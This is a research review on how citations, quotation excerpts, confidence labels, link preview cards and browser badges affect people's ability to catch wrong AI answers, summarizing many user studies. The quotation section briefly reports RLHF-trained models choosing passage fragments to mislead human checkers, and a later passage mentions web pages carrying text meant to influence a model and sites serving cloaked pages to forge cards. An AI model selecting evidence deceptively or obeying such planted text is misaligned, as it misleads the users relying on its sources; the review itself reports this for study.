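He and Liu say their scoring method is about as reliable as human experts. They cite Peczuh, Lehman and colleagues (2025), in *Toward LLM-Supported Automated Assessment of Critical Thinking Subskills*, who compared GPT-5 with trained human raters on 200 school essays. The comparison uses Krippendorff's alpha:

*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

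A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. GPT-5 scored 0.70 for synthesizing sources, 0.40 for both counterarguments and facts, 0.32 for drawing conclusions, 0.29 for fallacies and 0.04 for evaluating evidence. Peczuh and colleagues had required at least 0.6 from their human raters, so only synthesis met that standard.

Even the result for synthesis may not carry over to He and Liu's experiment. In 95% of the school essays, the students cited one source or none, so GPT-5's scores could match the raters' largely by tracking the number of sources. Participants in the experiment had to cite at least four, so a scorer would have to judge how well they combined their sources, which is harder. The participants' essays also averaged only about 125 words, with a citation about every 23 words, which left little room for an argument.

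The score for evaluating evidence is a bigger problem, because GPT-5 agreed with human raters on this skill barely more than chance would predict. That leaves almost no support for He and Liu's conclusion that hover cards encourage closer scrutiny of individual sources, which they drew because scores on this skill rose with the number of citations in that layout.

Random scoring errors would tend to hide differences between layouts. Systematic errors could create false differences, for example if the model gives longer essays higher scores and people with longer conversations write longer essays. The relationship between length and model scores varies. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), a language model's scores were less closely related to length than human scores on one set of essays and more closely related on another. Average essay length did not differ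 significantly between the four layouts, but He and Liu did not control for it when they estimated the effect of citation count.

### Choosing a layout to encourage checking

A designer has to decide what counts as a check before choosing a layout. The collapsible list did best at getting people to open pages, and hover cards did worst. But hiding a site's name so that people have to click to see it would be a poor way to raise the checking rate, because readers learn less from a click that reveals only the publisher than from a hover card.

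A better option is to keep the details visible and add the passage that supports the claim. The extracts in the experiment were short, and nobody tested whether they contained the relevant evidence. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) presents citations that unfold to show supporting and contradicting excerpts. In a lab study, readers drew more in-depth information from the sources with these than with standard citations. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with evidence when it appeared in dropdown panels inside the answer. But added detail can be hard to read. Some of the NASA participants had to read nested windows a line or two at a time on a laptop.

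User ratings are a poor guide to which layout encourages checking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested features that make people think before they accept an AI system's plan for a writing task. The feature that most reduced overreliance was not the one users considered most helpful. A designer who relied on satisfaction scores might choose a smoother workflow that led to less checking.

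He and Liu propose switching between layouts, with hover cards while people draft and a sidebar while they review. This is reasonable for long research tasks, where people compare many sources, but no participant in the experiment used both layouts. For a quick question with two or three citations, the essay scores give no reason to prefer a sidebar. Other designs delay the click itself.

None of the four layouts has been shown to help people notice when a source does not support the answer, which is the most relevant test. He and Liu did not plant any errors or check whether the cited pages backed the chatbot's claims. A participant could have earned a high synthesis score for skillfully combining five sources while repeating a claim that none of them supported.

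## When sources help readers catch errors

To test whether sources help people notice mistakes, researchers have to include some answers they know are wrong. In two experiments that did this, people believed or accepted fewer wrong answers when the answers came with sources. The improvement was very large when the evidence was on the screen with the error marked in red. It was much smaller when people had to open a page and find the evidence themselves.

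### Data claims that open their own calculation

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (Law, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about clickstreams, which are records of what each visitor does on a website. Its citations open a calculation instead of a web page. In one example, the chatbot reports that 31.3% of mobile shoppers in South Africa abandoned their carts. Hovering over the figure opens a panel showing how the system calculated it. The system selected mobile sessions from South Africa, found that 67.3% added an item to the cart and 36% reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

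Law and colleagues tested these citations in two experiments, each with 90 people whose work involved data analysis. Participants rated ten statements about an online shop's visitors on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). In each experiment, 30 people saw only the statements, 30 saw them with Python code and its output, and 30 saw them with each statement's citation panel already open. All ten statements were true in the first experiment, but four were false in the second. One false statement gave a ratio of 1,844 as "over 2,000", and another gave a figure for visitors of all ages as the figure for those aged 45 to 70.

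| Average rating | No explanation | Code | Citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements, first experiment | 0.93 | 2.44 | 2.55 |
| True statements, second experiment | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
| False statements, second experiment | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

People shown citations rated false statements 3.8 points lower than people given no explanation, and 2.2 points lower than people shown code. The 95% intervals for these differences, calculated from the published standard deviations, are roughly 3.2 to 4.4 and 1.6 to 2.8. Scores for telling true statements from false ones were −0.5 with no explanation, 2.4 with code and 5.0 with citations. Ratings of true statements did not differ significantly between citations and code in either experiment.

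However, the citations in the second experiment also pointed out the errors. They imitated a fact-checking program that runs after the chatbot has answered, with the false figure and the conflicting part of the panel already marked in red. Participants could have rated these statements correctly just by trusting the color, and Law and colleagues attribute the result partly to the highlighting. The red marks were also never wrong, whereas a real checker would miss some errors and flag some true statements.

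The code is a better test of evidence on its own because it came without warnings. People who saw the code rated false statements 1.6 points lower, and true statements 1.3 points higher, than people who saw no explanation. More than half of them were beginners at coding or had never coded, and their average rating of the false statements was close to neutral. One participant who missed the errors wrote that the facts "mostly matched the code outputs". The experiment had no group that saw the panels without red marks, so it didn't measure how much easier evidence is to use in that form.

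Citations also affected how reliable people found the chatbot overall. When every statement was true, people with citations rated it 2.60 for reliability, about the same as people with code. When four in ten statements were false, people with citations rated it 0.77, which was more accurate than the 1.80 from people with code.

### Links on right and wrong answers

Law and colleagues measured only what people thought of the statements. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues measured reliance, meaning whether people adopted an AI system's answer as their own. In August 2024, 308 US adults each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question they saw a response from a fictional assistant called Theta, which was wrong half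 the time.

Each response included a paragraph of explanation, three clickable links, both, or neither. Every participant saw each combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The links came from Perplexity and led to real, relevant pages that were mostly accurate, unlike the random and faulty links that still raised trust in earlier experiments.

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
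|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with Theta more, whether it was right or wrong. Without an explanation, links made reliance more appropriate, raising agreement with right answers by 6 percentage points and lowering agreement with wrong ones by 10. The difference between these effects was significant (*p* = 0.002).

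AI answers nearly always contain some explanation, so the second and fourth rows are closer to real products. In those rows, links raised acceptance of right answers by less than 2 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 6 points, and people still accepted 77% of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues chose unusually hard questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible. People would probably catch more errors on easier questions, with or without links.

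Leaving out the explanation helps people catch errors, but it also makes them reject more right answers. If *a* is the share of answers that the assistant gets right, adding an explanation to the links breaks even when

6.5*a* = 8.7(1 − *a*)

or at about 57%. An assistant that is right more often than this would leave its users with more correct answers overall if it gave both, assuming that people behave the same way when errors are rarer.

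#### Opening a source was not enough

Participants opened a source for about a quarter of the responses with links, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they opened a source, 24% if they left the links unopened, and 19.5% if there were no links. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more careful.

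Even after opening a source, people accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. Some may have opened a relevant page but missed the information they needed. For example, one of the links for the Brazil question led to the country's full entry in the CIA's World Factbook, where the population is one figure among hundreds.

Others judged answers by whether they had links, without reading the sources. In their comments, 29 participants said they had rejected answers because there were no sources. Rejecting unsourced answers makes sense if an assistant tends to omit sources when it is wrong, but in this experiment right and wrong answers lacked links equally often.

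### Confidence labels and source icons

*When Should I Trust This?* tests designs that show how reliable an answer is without requiring people to open anything. The researchers interviewed eight AI chatbot users, surveyed 1,000, and ran an experiment with 5,151, all in the United States.

Interviewees wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high". But some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and one person thought that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked. Interviewees also wanted sources they could inspect, preferably with excerpts showing which part of the source the answer had used. One admitted that she probably wouldn't open a link if she were in a rush. Survey respondents said they reviewed an AI's sources more often than they asked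 it for a confidence rating.

In the experiment, each participant saw a screenshot of one conversation about caring for a houseplant, a physics problem, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was either right or wrong. It came with one of five indicators or with none:

- a label giving high or low confidence
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a confidence of 85% or 30%
- a row of source icons
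- source icons with a sentence about how well the sources agreed

On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong answers at 3.63. Those who saw a confidence indicator rated answers marked "high confidence" at 3.77 and answers marked "low confidence" at 3.62. Both gaps are 0.15 points, so marking a wrong answer "high confidence" could cancel out the small difference people noticed on their own. None of the confidence designs significantly widened the gap between ratings of right and wrong answers.

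At first, source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages did, by about 0.16 standard deviations, even though most interviewees had preferred percentages to labels. But none of the indicators significantly changed trust or perceived accuracy compared with having no indicator. When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between designs disappeared. This is not much of a criticism of the designs, since people who know whether the answer is right no longer need an indicator.

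A more important limitation is that participants saw screenshots, so they couldn't open the sources. The researchers also showed both high and low confidence with right and wrong answers, so the indicators gave participants no real information about accuracy. The experiment is good evidence that the appearance of sources does little to help people judge an answer, but it didn't test whether these designs would help if people could read the evidence.

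### The cost of checking

Checking takes time, and most answers are right, so leaving a source unopened is often reasonable. A check is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents exceeds the effort:

*p* × *q* × *L* > *k*

Here *p* is the reader's estimate of the chance that the answer is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would expose the error, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *k* is the effort of checking. If a check always exposes an error, *q* is 1, and the reader need only compare *pL*, the expected loss from an undetected error, with *k*.

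*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI system that sometimes made mistakes. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanations were easier to check and when a correct answer paid more. Explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made no difference on easy ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that an explanation helps only if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task alone. By the same reasoning, a link to a forty-page report is little help to someone who could find the answer faster with a new search.

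The following example uses invented numbers. An assistant tells a traveler that her ticket is valid on an earlier train and cites the railway's conditions of travel. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the answer is wrong, in which case she would pay a $40 penalty. She values her time at 50 cents a minute. Finding the rule in the full document would take six minutes. A link to the exact paragraph would cut this to two minutes, and a quotation beside the answer would take 15 seconds to read. The full document and the exact link both show the surrounding text, so she would catch an error 90% of the time with either. With the quotation she would catch it only 60% of the time, because the quotation may leave out an exception.

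| What the citation provides | Cost of effort | Chance of exposing an error | Net benefit with $40 at stake | Net benefit with $400 at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the full document | $3.00 | 90% | −$1.20 | $15.00 |
| Link to the exact paragraph | $1.00 | 90% | $0.80 | $17.00 |
| Quotation beside the answer | $0.13 | 60% | $1.08 | $11.88 |

With $40 at stake, she has no reason to open the full document. The exact link and the quotation are both worth her time, and the quotation is the better choice because it is so quick to read. With $400 at stake, the exact link is best because the risk of missing an exception outweighs the time saved. A product that offers only quotations would therefore suit small decisions better than large ones.

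A citation can also discourage checking by making the answer look more reliable. If seeing a link lowers the traveler's estimate of the chance of an error from 5% to 2%, the expected benefit of following the exact link falls to 0.02 × 0.9 × $40 = $0.72. This is less than the $1 it costs, so she no longer checks, although the answer is as likely to be wrong as before.

Sources should therefore help most when their evidence is relevant enough to expose an error, readers can reach it quickly, and readers have some reason to doubt the answer.

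### Reasons to doubt

One user quoted in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) said they were more likely to verify an answer when a mistake would matter more, when they knew less about the subject, and when the answer seemed illogical. In that study, 51% of participants said they checked answers selectively, 38% always, and 11% never.

Sometimes the answer itself gives readers a reason to doubt it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. For example, one of Theta's explanations stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation was inconsistent and 83% of the time when it was consistent. With only three inconsistent explanations,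 part of the difference may come from the questions themselves.

A smooth explanation can keep readers from catching errors, because a reader who finds nothing wrong with it may never check the source that contradicts it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren (2026) gave people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and an easy way to inspect the evidence. People looked at the evidence less often when the verdict came with a written explanation, but still turned to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed.

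### Passages instead of pages

An application can show the cited passage as an excerpt beside the answer, or it can link to the source so that the browser scrolls to a particular sentence and highlights it. Either way, the reader doesn't have to search the page for the passage, but only the link shows the surrounding text.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared excerpts with whole documents. In the study, 162 people judged 15 AI-generated answers about three science news articles, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, and a third had an explanation by a second AI system. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the group averages, assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong.

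| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Correct judgments | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |
| Right answers accepted | about 91% | about 84% | about 98% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but they made different kinds of mistakes. People shown paragraphs caught about twice as many wrong answers as people shown an AI explanation, though they also rejected more correct ones. The explanation was the least helpful for finding errors because it was the fastest to use and led people to trust the answers most.

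The paragraphs worked less well for answers that summarized or listed several points. People with the full article were more accurate on these answers, although the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Irons and colleagues suggest that people may have rejected answers when the paragraphs did not contain enough information to confirm them. The researchers excluded articles for which participants had barely used the material provided, so the results show how well each format works when people check but not how many people would.

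Quotations are also faster to verify than reworded text. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) timed 31 people as they decided whether cited passages supported sentences in AI answers. Sentences that paraphrased a source took over 40% longer to verify than direct quotations, and some freely written answers took up to three times as long. But people found answers made of quotations less useful. When asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country, the quoting system gave four sentences about the films and their directors and left the reader to work out the answer, whereas a more freely written answer began with "No".

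The order of the evidence also affects how well readers check claims. In *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026), people verified claims successfully 94% of the time when a language model ranked the evidence sentences, compared with 74% when it only selected them. With ranking, they also read fewer sentences before deciding, an average of 2.5 instead of 3.9.

### When a quotation misleads

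Suppose the traveler's assistant quotes the railway as saying "Tickets are valid on any train that day", but the next sentence in the document excludes trains before 9:30. The quotation is genuine and relevant, but it leads her to the wrong conclusion. She might have been more careful if the assistant had given no quotation.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) describes models that picked fragments of a passage to support wrong answers. Even people who tried to check the evidence against the passage had difficulty. Poor selection can also make a right answer look wrong. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), two models argued for different answers and supported them with quotations from a story. When judges chose the wrong answer, it was most often because the model defending the right one had chosen its quotations badly.

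Showing quotations from both sides does not reliably help readers catch errors. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), people read arguments and extracts for two competing answers and had limited time with the full text. They did no better than people who saw no arguments.

Models can also misquote their sources. An expert quoted in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that Gemini 3.0 had misquoted a scientific paper and then criticized its authors for the misquoted claim. Developers can prevent this by having the application copy quotations directly from the source, as the question-answering system in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) does with research papers. Copying guarantees that the quoted words are in the document, but the next sentence of the answer may still be inconsistent with them.

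A link to the exact place in the document lets readers check a quotation's context, but they have little reason to click it if the quotation already seems convincing. Showing the sentences before and after the quotation would add a few seconds of reading, and the traveler would see the exception without clicking.

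## Link preview cards on social platforms

When someone shares a link on Facebook, Slack or WhatsApp, the platform usually adds a preview card with the page's title, a description and an image. Source cards in AI answers look much the same and often draw on the same information. Research on preview cards suggests that a card can misrepresent the page behind it, and that a picture can make a statement seem truer without supporting it.

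### How a platform makes a card

When someone posts a link, the platform's server normally fetches the page and looks in its code for metadata, which is information about the page that visitors don't see. The most common format is Open Graph, which Facebook introduced. It requires a title, content type, image and permanent address, while a short description and the site's name are optional. The platform shows some of these items in a preview card and usually leaves out most of the web address.

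Suppose a town library has a page about its winter opening hours. A card for the page might contain the following:

| Part of the card | What readers see | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Winter opening hours | The library |
| Description | Open six days a week, with free hot chocolate on Saturdays | The library |
| Image | The reading room in the snow | The library |
| Site name | Harbortown Public Library | The library |
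| Domain | harbortown-library.example | The platform, from the posted link |
| Layout | Large image above the title | The platform |

A library could supply a photograph of a much grander building for its preview card, and the platform would display it. The library has less freedom over its domain, because it has to register one that nobody else owns. That requirement protects readers only if the platform takes the domain shown on the card from the link itself, and some platforms have taken it from the metadata instead.

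### Twenty platforms in 2020

In *Deceptive Previews*, Stivala and Pellegrino (2020) tested ten social networks and ten messaging apps. They varied the metadata across their own test pages, posted links to them, and recorded what appeared on each card.

Stivala and Pellegrino found 14 different card layouts. Sixteen platforms displayed the page's title in every test, and 14 always displayed a domain. None of the social networks put the full address on the card, although messaging apps generally left it in the message above. On five of the social networks, hovering over a card showed a shortened address or the address of an intermediate page instead of the final address. They suspect that this variety keeps people from learning which parts of a card matter for security, but they did not test this on users.

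Cards could also go out of date. Eight of the ten social networks fetched the page on the day of the post and did not fetch it again during the next two weeks. If the library changed its hours in that time, the card would still show the old ones.

#### Harmless-looking cards for harmful pages

On four platforms (Facebook, Xing, Plurk and Slack), someone who controlled only the contents of a harmful page could get a preview card that looked identical to a harmless page's card. Plurk displayed no domain. The others could display a false site name or domain, or keep an old card after the link was removed from the message.

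On the other 16 platforms, the link's real domain or address remained visible, so the attacker also had to register a domain. A careful reader could notice the mismatch, but only if they knew the right domain. The study does not show how many people these cards would fool.

Stivala and Pellegrino also tested whether platforms stopped links that security services had already listed as malicious. They report that 18 of the 20 platforms took no measures against known malicious links or software. That figure includes Medium and Plurk, where they couldn't hide their posts from the public and so tested only a harmless file that antivirus programs recognize. Of the 18 platforms tested with known phishing links, 16 took no measures, and eight of those 16 showed a full preview card that looked no different from any other.

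Twitter refused to publish a link listed as harmful. LinkedIn published it but sent anyone who clicked to a warning page. Both defenses failed when the link led to the harmful page through another address.

Many browsers warn people about listed pages, so a platform might reasonably leave the warning to the browser. But the browsers built into six of the apps, including WhatsApp and Instagram, gave no warning by default. Of the separate mobile browsers tested, only Firefox for Android warned correctly. Desktop browsers were more consistent.

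#### Seven recommendations

Stivala and Pellegrino recommend that platforms:

1. agree on what a card contains and how to build it
2. always show the domain or the full address
3. prevent people from changing a link after posting it, or rebuild the card when they do
4. build the card from the linked page, not from other pages it refers to
5. never fill one kind of field with another, such as a site name in the place for a domain
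6. check links against lists of harmful pages when creating the card
7. check every address that a link passes through, not just the one in the post

Most of these measures help readers see where a link goes or stop them from reaching a known harmful page. None ensures that the title and description are accurate. Stivala and Pellegrino say platforms can't verify their accuracy because they can't judge whether an image or title suits a page.

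### Forged cards in 2024

Four years later, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Seeing is (Not) Believing* that cards could still be forged on all seven platforms they tested that read metadata: Facebook, Pinterest, Telegram, Slack, Discord, WhatsApp and LinkedIn. The earlier study had included all of these except Discord.

In these attacks, a website recognized the platform's fetching program and gave it a different page from the one people would see. The card could therefore match the page the platform had fetched and still mislead everyone who clicked. LinkedIn's check for listed links may still have been working even though LinkedIn was among the seven, since a new harmful page might not be on any list.

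Huang and colleagues also examined services that make cards with software the platforms supply, which lets a developer set the title, description and image directly instead of taking them from the page. These services could produce forged cards for six more platforms, including WeChat, TikTok and QQ.

Only two of eight services that make link preview cards checked whether a link was safe. One refused to make a card unless the website had registered with the Chinese authorities, and the other could warn people after they clicked. Some services checked the card's text and image for content that broke the rules, but none dealt with mismatches between the card and the page.

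Forged cards typically lasted about ten hours on one service and two days on two others. On a fourth, they often lasted more than three days. On services without checks, they could remain until users reported them or the platform noticed. Cards based on false metadata stayed up until people reported them or shared them very widely.

Huang and colleagues say little about how many cards they tried or how they measured these times, so the durations are rough. Their results cover defenses only up to May 2024. The researchers attribute the lack of metadata checks partly to businesses, which design cards to promote themselves and would be hard to hold to one standard.

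One recommendation is that platforms compare each card with the underlying page and check where the link finally leads. The comparison would have to use the page that people see. If a platform fetched the page again with the program it used to make the card, the site would recognize that program and return the same harmless version.

### Photographs that add no evidence

Even an accurate card may affect what people believe. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness*, Newman, Garry and colleagues (2012) studied photographs that relate to a claim but provide no evidence for or against it. Students saw the names of famous people and had about three seconds to respond to each. Half the names appeared with a photograph of the person at work. Some students judged the claim "This famous person is alive", and others judged "This famous person is dead".

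A photograph of an unfamiliar person made people more likely to call a claim about that person true, whether the claim was that the person was alive or dead. For example, a picture of John Key, then New Zealand's prime minister, at a podium could increase belief in either claim. The effect was smaller and not statistically significant for familiar names.

The size of the effect can be expressed as

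*d* = average difference within a person / standard deviation of those differences

Here the difference is between a person's responses with and without photographs. The published test statistics imply these values:

| Experiment | People | What they judged | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 92 | Whether famous people were alive or dead | 0.23 |
| 1B | 48 | The same, with different names | 0.47 |
| 2 | 54 | The same, with a photograph or a description of it | 0.44 |
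| 3 | 70 | Trivia, such as whether macadamias are related to peaches | 0.31 |

In the second experiment, a few words describing the photograph, such as the person's hair and occupation, increased belief about as much as the photograph did, so the effect doesn't depend on people seeing photographs as proof. The result also suggests that an uninformative description on a card could increase belief even without an image.

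#### Later experiments

Larger experiments have found a smaller effect. *The Photo-Truthiness Effect* (King-Nyberg, 2025) reports six preregistered experiments with trivia claims. Across five of them, the average effect was 0.21 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.28) when people saw the photograph while judging the claim. In the last experiment, people judged 58% of claims with photographs to be true, compared with 54% of claims without.

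The average leaves out an experiment with 138 people in this condition, which found a nonsignificant effect of 0.11. Including it would lower the average to about 0.19. King-Nyberg attributes the weak result to chance, since an experiment needs about 255 people to have a 90% probability of detecting an effect this small. Selected earlier studies also average around 0.20, though journals may have favored positive results.

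The leading explanation is that a related picture makes a claim easier to understand or imagine, and people mistake that ease for truth. Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021), in *When photos backfire*, tested this with comparisons such as whether shrimp would rise in price more than another commodity. According to King-Nyberg, a picture of shrimp, the subject of the sentence, increased belief in the claim, while a picture of the other commodity reduced it. A picture can therefore make people less likely to believe a claim if it makes the sentence harder to follow.

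King-Nyberg describes an experiment from *The effect of nonprobative photographs on truthiness persists over time* (2013) in which people judged claims with photographs, then judged the same claims again 48 hours later without them. The earlier photographs influenced the second set of answers almost as strongly as the first.

### Pictures beside headlines

Headlines with pictures resemble preview cards more closely than trivia questions do. *Pictures and repeated exposure increase perceived accuracy of news headlines* (Smelter and Calvillo, 2020) reports four experiments with 659 people in which pictures made headlines seem more accurate. The increase was similar for true and false headlines, so pictures didn't help people tell them apart. Fenn, Ramsay and colleagues (2019) found much the same for general knowledge statements in a simulated social media feed, where photographs also made people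 more willing to like and share the statements.

Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, found no significant effect of pictures on perceived truth in three experiments. In one, 64 people in Germany saw 60 headlines in a layout like Facebook's. Headlines with pictures scored 3.63 for truth on a six-point scale, and those without scored 3.58.

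These experiments were too small to rule out the usual effect. With 64 to 91 people each, they had roughly a 35% to 50% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2. All three differences were in the expected direction. Overall, the evidence favors a small effect that varies with the material.

Headlines attributed to a well-known news organization scored 3.90, compared with 3.49 for headlines with no source. This difference was about eight times as large as the one for pictures. The researchers assigned the sources themselves, so a familiar name raised belief in a headline that the organization might never have published.

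Headlines attributed to invented news sites scored 3.43 for belief, about the same as headlines with no source, even though participants rated these sites as untrustworthy when asked directly. Naming a source can therefore raise belief in a statement more easily than lower it.

#### When a boost to belief does harm

If pictures increase belief in true and false statements equally, they can do more good than harm when most statements are true. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 statements, of which 900 are true, and pictures raise the share of both true and false statements that readers accept by four percentage points. Readers accept 36 more true statements and 4 more false ones. The pictures do net harm only if accepting a false statement does more than nine times as much harm as accepting a true one does good.

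This may be acceptable for trivia but not for drug doses. It also assumes that whoever chooses the pictures does so regardless of which statements are true. Someone who forges a card chooses a picture to make a false statement or a harmful link convincing, and then there are no true statements to offset the harm.

### From social platforms to AI answers

Photographs had the clearest effect on unfamiliar names and difficult trivia, and people tend to know little about the subjects they ask an assistant about, so the effect might carry over to AI answers. But participants in those experiments often had only a few seconds to judge a single sentence. An AI answer also gives readers an explanation to consider, and the picture on a source card may relate to the page as a whole rather than to the statement that cites it.

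The effect may also depend on whether people see some statements with pictures and others without. According to King-Nyberg, *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* (2015) found that photographs related to a claim increased belief when the same person also judged claims without photographs, but not when each person saw only one format. The comparison between groups may have been too small to detect a weak effect. If the finding holds, a card with an image beside one statement in an answer could make people more likely to believe that statement than the others, while similar cards beside every statement might make little difference.

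This could help explain why *When Should I Trust This?*, described earlier, found that source icons did not significantly change trust. Each participant saw only one answer, so nobody could compare an answer with icons to one without. Icons are also much less vivid than photographs, so the result doesn't show how images on source cards would affect trust. A better test would give each reader several answers, vary the images on the cards within each answer, and include some statements that the cited pages don't support.

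Readers may also treat the two kinds of card differently because of who appears to have chosen the link. On a social platform, they can see who posted it. In an AI answer, the card is part of the answer, so readers may assume that the assistant has read the page and vouches for it, even when the website's owner wrote all of the card's text. A forged card might therefore be more convincing in an AI answer, especially to people who already trust the assistant.

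An AI application can build a better preview card than a social platform can, because it has the statement that the page is supposed to support, which a platform often lacks. It can therefore replace the page owner's description with the relevant passage. The experiments with excerpts suggest that such a passage can help readers catch errors without opening the page.

The application can also take the domain from the address the link finally reaches and keep it separate from any site name the owner supplies. The library's card would then show harbortown-library.example even if the metadata named a national newspaper. This would not certify that the site is reliable, as a rating might, or help readers who don't recognize a lookalike domain. But a familiar publisher's name strongly affects belief, so the application should at least make sure the name is genuine.

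A description written by the application can still be wrong. The model might summarize the page inaccurately, or the page might contain text designed to influence the model. Even if the card quotes the page directly, the website could send the application a different page from the one readers see. The application could check for this by fetching the page again in a way the website doesn't recognize, and omit the card if the two versions differ in substance.

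## Browser padlocks and news-site ratings

Most of the text on a preview card comes from the page's owner. A source badge is supposed to add an independent opinion, because someone else decides which sites get one. For years, web browsers showed two such badges, a padlock and the name of the company behind a site. More recently, the company NewsGuard has put ratings beside links to news sites. The browser badges gave people little protection against fake sites, and in a large field experiment NewsGuard's ratings did not measurably change what people read on average.

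### What the browser badges certified

A padlock in the address bar meant that the page had arrived over HTTPS, which encrypts the connection so that nobody in between can read or alter the data. A site needs a certificate to use HTTPS, but the ordinary kind is cheap and easy to get, and the site's owner only has to prove control of the domain. A thief could imitate the library described earlier by registering harbortown-1ibrary.example, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l, and get a certificate for it. The padlock would be accurate, because the connection would be encrypted, but visitors would be sending their passwords to the thief.

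Browsers displayed a company's name and country beside the web address only if its site had an Extended Validation (EV) certificate. To issue one, a certificate authority spends days or weeks checking which legal entity owns the site, and charges more for it. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) points out that, under the rules for these certificates, having one does not guarantee that a company is honest or safe to deal with. Even a correct name could be confusing, as when visitors to the personal finance site mint.com saw "Intuit Inc."

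Many people thought the padlock meant much more than encryption. Von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark, in *It builds trust with the customers*, report a Google survey of 1,880 American Chrome users, who could choose several meanings for the icon. About 70% chose a secure connection, but 74% chose a secure website and 51% thought it was safe to enter data there. Only 11% chose the secure connection and nothing else. That is a strict test, since some people may see little difference between a secure website and a secure connection. The belief that data is safe with whoever runs the site is harder to excuse. Separate research in the UK found that only 5% of adults understood the padlock, according to Carroll, in *Do you know what the padlock icon on your web browser means?*

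### Fake banks in the laboratory

Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst, in *Why Phishing Works* (2006), asked 22 university students and staff to judge whether 19 websites were genuine. Twelve were fakes, most of them copied from real phishing attacks. Participants judged 11.6 sites correctly on average, while random guessing would have averaged 9.5. They knew some sites were fake, so they were probably more careful than people paying a bill online.

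The most successful fake, which fooled 20 of the 22 participants, copied the Bank of the West's home page at an address with two v's in place of the w. The page included a picture of a padlock and a seal from Verisign, a certificate authority. Six people clicked the seal, which opened a genuine Verisign page about the real bank's certificate. To notice the trick, they had to compare the address on that page with the one in the address bar. The seal worked much like a citation that opens a trustworthy page about something else.

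Fifteen participants said they never paid attention to the browser's padlock. Some who did notice it gave more weight to padlocks inside the page, which anyone can put there, than to the one in the browser's frame. Another participant considered site icons a better sign of authenticity than encryption because they "cannot be copied", although they are easy to copy. *Deceit and Deception*, a larger phishing study, also found that third-party endorsement graphics made pages with deceptive domains seem more authentic.

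A genuine badge did not always help a legitimate site either. Seventeen of the 22 participants rejected a real page from the broker Etrade. The page had an encrypted connection, but it also had a plain design without graphics and an address on another company's domain.

### When the badge goes missing

A badge can protect people from a fake site only if they notice that the fake site doesn't have it. Schechter, Dhamija and colleagues tested this in *The Emperor's New Security Indicators* (2007) with 67 customers of one bank, who did small tasks such as looking up the date of their last statement. Twenty-eight of the customers used their own accounts, and the rest played the role of a customer, using a test account.

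The researchers first removed the padlock and the letters "https" from the browser. In the next task they also removed a picture that each customer had chosen when signing up for online banking. The bank showed this picture on its login page and told customers not to enter a password without it. In the last task, a full-page warning about the site's certificate appeared before the login page. The table shows how many people entered a password anyway, excluding those whose behavior the researchers could not confirm.

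| Change | All participants | People using their own accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Padlock and "https" removed | 63 of 63 | 27 of 27 |
| Personal picture also removed | 58 of 60 | 23 of 25 |
| Full-page warning added | 30 of 57 | 8 of 22 |

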